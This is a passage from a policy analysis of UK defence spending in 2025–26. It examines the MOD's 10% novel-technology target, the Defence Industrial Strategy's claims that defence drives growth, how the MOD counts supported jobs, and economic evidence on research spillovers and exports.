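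A minimum share can also give companies and investors reason to expect a market. But a percentage alone is a weak signal, because a firm that makes navigation software cannot tell from a figure like 12% whether anyone will buy it. techUK, a trade body, wants the government to turn its high-level commitments into "specific, funded programmes" with routes to market. It also found that the DIP had little on longer-term emerging technology such as photonics, which uses light to carry or process information. A target for equipment spending does little for research that is still years from producing equipment.

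The obvious risk is that the MOD meets its target by relabelling what it already buys. RUSI's *The Curious Case of the Delayed Investment Plan* had warned of "financial or political sleight of hand" in the plan as a whole, and called for annual figures for the largest programmes. The DIP mostly gives four-year totals, and does not list which programmes count as novel. Pollard's answer of February 2026 confirms that many existing ones do. This does not prove that the MOD is gaming the target, since an existing drone programme may be novel, but it does mean that the £11 billion cannot all be counted as new effort.

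A quota can also push a department to buy the wrong things. Air Vice-Marshal Philip Lester argues in the University of Exeter's *Defence procurement system must become more capable* that raising defence spending to 3% or 3.5% of GDP will never make up for weak priorities. The same applies to the 10% target. Older weapons still matter, and the MOD describes artillery as the most dependable weapon in all weather conditions. If officials needed another £200 million of "novel" spending in March to meet the target, they might fund a poor drone instead of good shells.

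Technologies also stop being novel over time. Jeremy Pocklington, the MOD's most senior civil servant, told the Public Accounts Committee's *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan* (2026) hearing that he did not know which drones the forces should be buying in five years' time, which is a good argument for a flexible definition. But small drones may be as ordinary as radios by then, and the MOD has not said whether a technology ever stops counting towards the target. If it never does, the target will get easier to meet every year.

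For now, the quota worry seems less pressing than relabelling, because the MOD plans to spend well above the floor. But that margin also weakens the floor's protection, because in 2029/30 the department could cut about £1.2 billion from the £3.2 billion it plans to spend on novel technology and still keep the pledge.

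## The Defence Industrial Strategy and the claim that defence drives growth

UKDI and the 10% pledge concern what the MOD buys and how quickly. The Defence Industrial Strategy of September 2025 adds a promise to make defence "an engine for growth". That promise matters more now that Healey has moved to the Treasury, because he has to choose between defence and other ways of making the country richer.

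### How Healey made the case

When Healey opened the consultation on the Defence Industrial Strategy in December 2024, he said that the defence sector "should be an engine for jobs and growth", according to the Ministry of Defence's *National security is the foundation for growth*. In his foreword to the finished strategy, which the ministry published nine months later, he promised that every pound spent would "make our Armed Forces stronger and the British public better off".

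Two days later, in *Defence Secretary Defence Investment Summit Speech*, Healey (2025) told investors that security alone was not enough, because people who pay more for defence need to see growth and jobs in return. This is a political reason to want growth from defence, and it doesn't show whether defence produces growth.

The next day at DSEI, the London arms fair, Healey (2025) called the combination of security and growth a "win-win" in *Defence Secretary's DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech*. His example was Project Octopus, in which Ukraine shares the design of a cheap interceptor drone and the UK mass-produces it for Ukrainian forces.

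Healey has continued to make this argument as Chancellor. On 7 September 2026 he said that the state should be an "early first customer" for promising British companies, adding "I did this at Defence" (Healey, 2026, *Chancellor John Healey's Growth Speech 2026*). At the Labour conference three weeks later, he spoke of hope earned through fiscal discipline, good work and strong industries (Healey, 2026, *John Healey addresses party conference for first time as Chancellor*).

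By then his examples had shifted from drones towards shipyards and heavy engineering. *Healey hails ‘new age of industrialisation’ brought by Royal Navy* (Alencar, 2026) previewed announcements of three floating docks and a £115 million marine research vessel. *UK’s Healey puts defense in focus for reindustrialization push* (Smout and Piper, 2026) reported that the docks were for submarines on the Clyde. Hits Radio's *Rolls-Royce to invest £300 million in UK* quoted him citing the company's investment in four British factories as evidence of "the new age of industrialisation". That money is private, and he gave nuclear reactors for clean energy as his example of what Rolls-Royce makes in Derby.

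Healey's case combines four claims:

- Security makes investment possible.
- Defence spending supports good jobs outside the South East.
- Military research spills over to civilian firms.
- A stronger defence industry will export more.

The security claim is the easiest to accept. In its December 2024 statement of intent, the Ministry of Defence noted that Ukraine's GDP fell by almost 30% in 2022 and that rebuilding might cost $486 billion over a decade. If British forces help to prevent a war on that scale, they pay for themselves many times over. But this argument justifies deterrence and gives little support to industrial policy, because a missile made abroad deters as well as one made in Britain unless the foreign supplier might withhold further deliveries.

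### What the strategy contains

The other three claims depend more on how the MOD spends its money. Healey put the government's investment behind the strategy at more than £770 million over three years. These are the main measures:

| Measure | How it should produce growth | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| £250 million for Defence Growth Deals | Strengthens local clusters of firms | First deals in 2025 |
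| £182 million for skills | Relieves shortages of engineers, welders and coders | Three years |
| £2.5 billion more spending with small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) | Gives small firms the revenue to expand | By May 2028 |
| Faster contracts | Gives firms income sooner and reassures investors | New buying measures by April 2026 |
| An offset rule | Makes foreign suppliers bring work or technology to the UK | First half of 2026, after consultation |
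| Support for "frontier industries", including AI | Favours sectors with civilian and export markets | To 2035 |

The growth deals cover Plymouth, South Yorkshire, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Plymouth's deal is for marine drones and Northern Ireland's is for cyber security, while South Yorkshire, which includes Healey's constituency, specialises in high-grade materials. An equal split would give each area £50 million. The MOD's model is Barrow-in-Furness, a single town that builds nuclear submarines and is receiving more than £200 million from the government over ten years.

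The skills money pays for measures such as five Defence Technical Excellence Colleges, which will train people over 16. This funding may matter more for growth than its size suggests, because if the supply of engineers is fixed, a bigger defence budget mostly moves them from civilian firms or raises their pay.

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) wants to cut the average wait for a contract from six years to two for major equipment such as frigates, and from three years to one for upgrades such as new sensors. It wants drones and software to move in three-month cycles. The first two targets measure time to contract, so the MOD could meet them even if the equipment arrives late.

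The SME target is easier to meet than it looks. It amounts to a 50% rise on 2023/24, to about £7.5 billion. Healey described this as spending "directly with SMEs", but the strategy also counts what SMEs earn as subcontractors. The MOD will also keep counting companies for three years after they outgrow the SME definition. There is a good reason for this, since a supplier's success would otherwise count against the target.

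Offsets are the most contentious idea. When the MOD buys a foreign aircraft, for example, the seller might have to use British parts or build a factory in the UK. The strategy cites Australia, where Boeing developed the Ghost Bat drone. But a supplier can add the cost of the obligation to its price, which leaves the MOD paying for the factory and getting fewer aircraft.

The Defence Industrial Strategy names twelve frontier industries, including AI, quantum technology, space and combat aircraft. The MOD chose them for their links to civilian markets, their appeal to private investors and their export potential. A list that long does little to set priorities. The strategy's examples of AI companies in London are Hadean, Palantir and Helsing, but Palantir has its headquarters in the United States and Helsing in Germany. Both can still create jobs in the UK, but much of the profit may go abroad.

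### What had happened by December 2026

The MOD has mostly delivered new organisations and appointments. UKDI, the National Armaments Director and a joint council with industry and unions are in place. Healey launched an advisory group of defence investors in September 2025.

The clearest missed deadline was for the DIP, which came at least six months late. The delay directly hurt the strategy, because the plan was supposed to give companies a reason to invest by showing them what the MOD would buy.

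Progress on contract times is hard to judge. Commercial X's average of 54 days is well under three months, but the team handles only some of the MOD's purchases, and Pearce said his group still lacked satisfactory performance measures in June 2026.

The growth deals and skills programmes have three-year budgets, and the SME target is due to be met by 2028, so it is too early to judge their results. The offset scheme was due to start by the end of June 2026. In the September remarks that Smout and Piper quote, the new Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, relied on a simpler idea, "buying British wherever our industry can deliver".

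### Jobs supported and jobs added

The strategy's best-known figure is that defence supports over 460,000 UK jobs. About 270,000 of these are in industry, and the other 190,000 or so are in the armed forces and civil service.

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) estimates the number of "supported" industry jobs from its own spending and from data on companies' turnover and employment, then adds jobs further down the supply chain. Roughly, if a tenth of a firm's sales go to the MOD, a tenth of its staff count as supported. This method does not account for what those people would do otherwise. Many are skilled engineers whom civilian firms would be glad to hire, so the number of jobs that exist only because of defence must be well below 460,000.

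The claim about regions is true but makes defence jobs look more evenly spread than they are. The strategy puts nearly 70% of direct defence jobs outside the South East, and its regional figures show that this also excludes London. About 73% of the UK's population lives outside those two regions, so London and the South East have a slightly larger share of the jobs than of the population. The South West has 96,600 direct jobs, more than any other region, and together with the South East it has over half the total. The North East and Northern Ireland have 3,300 each, about 1% of the total each. More defence spending will help poorer regions only if the MOD changes where the money goes, which is the purpose of the growth deals.

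Changes over time are even harder to interpret. In December 2024 the government's figure was 434,000 jobs, based on 2022/23. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) later corrected an error in that year's figures, according to its *MOD supported employment estimates*. In August 2026 the MOD announced in *British weapons jobs rise by more than 50% in a year* that industry jobs had risen by 26,000 in 2024/25. Yet Business News Wales' *Welsh Defence Jobs up by 1,000 as UK Government Investment Strengthens Industry* (2026) gives the new total as 462,000, barely above the strategy's figure for the year before. The MOD had probably lowered its earlier estimates, since its *MOD supported employment estimates* for 2024/25 include revisions to several years.

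The 50% rise in weapons jobs is also small in absolute terms. UK Defence Journal put it at about 2,000 jobs, from 3,900 to 5,900, in a category that includes fighting vehicles. The strategy cannot have caused any of the growth in 2024/25, because it came out five months after that financial year ended.

The DIP's promise of nearly 60,000 new jobs is a projection. The Ministry of Defence's *Estimates of future jobs supported by the Defence Investment Plan* lists inputs including past spending with UK industry, the jobs that spending supported and an inflation forecast. This suggests that the MOD worked out how many jobs a given sum supports and applied that ratio to its future budget. The MOD concedes that it lacks good data on efficiency gains, which would reduce the jobs figure.

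That caveat shows a problem with using jobs to measure growth. Lasting growth comes mainly from producing more per worker. If a shipyard learns to build a frigate with a fifth fewer people, the economy gains because the workers it no longer needs can make something else, but the MOD counts fewer supported jobs.

A better argument for the 60,000 jobs starts from Healey's point in September 2026 that nearly a million people aged 16 to 24 were not in work, education or training. If defence firms train and hire some of them, those jobs are a real addition. The MOD would have to track who fills the posts to show this.

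The government has also credited companies funded by DASA, now part of UKDI, with £974 million of value added, which is the value of their output minus what they paid for materials and services. But DASA chose companies because they looked promising, and some would have grown without its money. A fair test would compare the funded companies with applicants that narrowly missed out on funding.

Sabrina Howell and colleagues made that comparison for US Air Force research awards in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021). Winning an award raised firms' chances of attracting venture capital and further military contracts when they could propose their own ideas, but awards for tightly specified projects had no measurable effect. The result is encouraging for DASA's open calls, but it does not validate the £974 million figure.

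### What economists have found

The evidence is strongest for research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen (2025), examines whether government research funding displaces private research or encourages it. It covers industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France.

Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would mislead. The economists therefore used changes in national military research budgets, which depend largely on security and politics, to predict how much extra money each industry would receive. They found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% rise in privately funded research in the same industry or firm, and that productivity also rose.

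This supports Healey's claim about spillovers better than his examples do. He listed radar, antibiotics, jet engines and GPS among technologies "born of military need". His list leaves out projects that failed, and penicillin came from a hospital laboratory, although the war sped up its mass production. Healey admitted that the UK has not always turned military breakthroughs into wider benefits, and launched an alliance of academics, investors and four large defence companies to improve this.

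The study does not show that defence is the best place for research money, since the same sum might have done more in medicine or energy. It also predates the current AI boom, in which civilian companies lead. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) accepts that much of the best innovation is now in the civil sector. In AI, the MOD will therefore often adapt civilian technology, and it may contribute to growth mainly as an early customer.

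Ethan Ilzetzki of the London School of Economics reviewed the evidence on military build-ups in *Guns and Growth* (2025), a report for the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre. He estimated that if European countries raised defence spending from 2% to 3.5% of GDP, their output would rise by 0.9% to 1.5%, or 60p to £1 for each extra £1 spent. At the lower end, the extra spending displaces a good deal of private activity.

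He also estimated that a temporary increase of 1% of GDP could raise long-run productivity by about 0.25%, through research and manufacturers learning as they produce more. The DIP's extra £15 billion is about 0.1% of GDP a year. If the effect is proportional, the gain would be about 0.025%, too small to notice in the national statistics.

Even that may be generous, because Ilzetzki's more favourable results assume that governments borrow at first and buy advanced equipment at home. But the UK is paying for part of the DIP by cutting investment by other departments, including transport and energy. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, estimated in *Public investment and potential output* (2024) that a lasting rise in public investment of 1% of GDP would increase what the economy can produce by just under 0.5% after five years and about 2.5% after fifty. That is an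 average across all public investment. A railway that carries workers and goods should do more for private firms than a warship, so moving money from transport to defence could reduce growth.

What the MOD buys therefore matters at least as much as how much it spends. Research can produce ideas that other firms use for decades. Firms learn less from building more of an existing design, though a factory may get better at making it. Buying finished equipment from abroad sends most of the work and the learning to another country.

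The strategy likewise describes research as the area where the MOD has the greatest potential for spillovers. But the MOD's research and development budget is just over £2 billion in 2026/27, about 3% of its total spending, and most of the DIP's extra money is for day-to-day costs such as training and repairs. These may be the right military priorities, but the evidence for growth is strongest for research.

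### Exports

Exports can raise national income if they bring in foreign money for work that British firms do well. The strategy created an Office of Defence Exports within the MOD, which can negotiate directly with other governments. For purchases of £400 million or more, officials must also assess whether the equipment could sell abroad. This requirement addresses the MOD's tendency to order equipment so specialised that few other buyers want it.

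Healey's main example was Norway's £10 billion order for British frigates, which he said would secure at least 4,000 jobs for 15 years. BAE Systems builds the ships in Glasgow, and more than 430 firms are in the supply chain. The strategy claims that the deal will "boost the UK economy by £10 billion", but this equates the price with the benefit. Some parts will be imports, and many workers would otherwise have had other jobs. Even the full £10 billion, spread over 15 years, is less than £700 million a year, or about 0.02% of GDP.

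The government also takes on risk to win such orders. UK Export Finance, the state export credit agency, provided nearly £10 billion of support for Polish air defence in 2024/25. If a customer fails to pay, British taxpayers may bear some of the loss.

### Supporters and critics

In the Ministry of Defence's launch announcement, Kevin Craven, chief executive of the aerospace and defence trade body ADS, welcomed the government's decision to make defence a priority for growth. Healey later cited an ADS calculation that the plans would create 50,000 extra defence jobs within a decade. ADS knows the industry well, but its members stand to win the contracts. The unions Prospect, Unite and GMB have a similar interest, because the strategy gives them a central part in training and unions now have a say in the joint council, which they did not have in its predecessor.

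Some economists reject the claim that defence spending drives growth. *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth* (2013), by Paul Dunne and Nan Tian, surveys nearly 170 studies and concludes that military spending tends to reduce growth, particularly in research that includes the years after the Cold War. The studies cover a wide range of countries, many of them poorer than the UK, so the finding may not apply to the UK.

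In 2011, Robert Pollin and Heidi Garrett-Peltier of the University of Massachusetts estimated that $1 billion of US military spending created about 11,200 jobs, compared with 17,200 for the same spending on health care and 26,700 on education. Part of the gap reflects lower pay in health care and education, and employing more people for the same money does not necessarily produce more growth. But the estimates weaken the case for defence spending if ministers justify it by the number of jobs it creates.

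### How the MOD will measure success

The Ministry of Defence chose a broad set of indicators for its growth aim, to be reported each year until 2035. They include the share of the ministry's budget spent on research, the regional spread of its spending, completed training, venture capital for defence firms and the number of companies that grow large.

Most of these indicators measure what goes into the industry or how big it becomes, and none measures the effect on national output or compares defence with another use of the money. The MOD could improve on every indicator while the economy gained nothing, for instance if investors and engineers simply moved from civilian technology to defence.

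The MOD admits in the strategy that change in the sector is difficult to monitor because data are limited, as defence is hard to define and many firms also sell to civilians. It plans to collect better figures with the Office for National Statistics and then concentrate on a few measures, such as business investment, private research and wages. Wages would be the most useful addition, since higher pay in defence would suggest more productive work. But wages would also rise if defence firms were competing for too few engineers, so the MOD would need to track output per worker as well.
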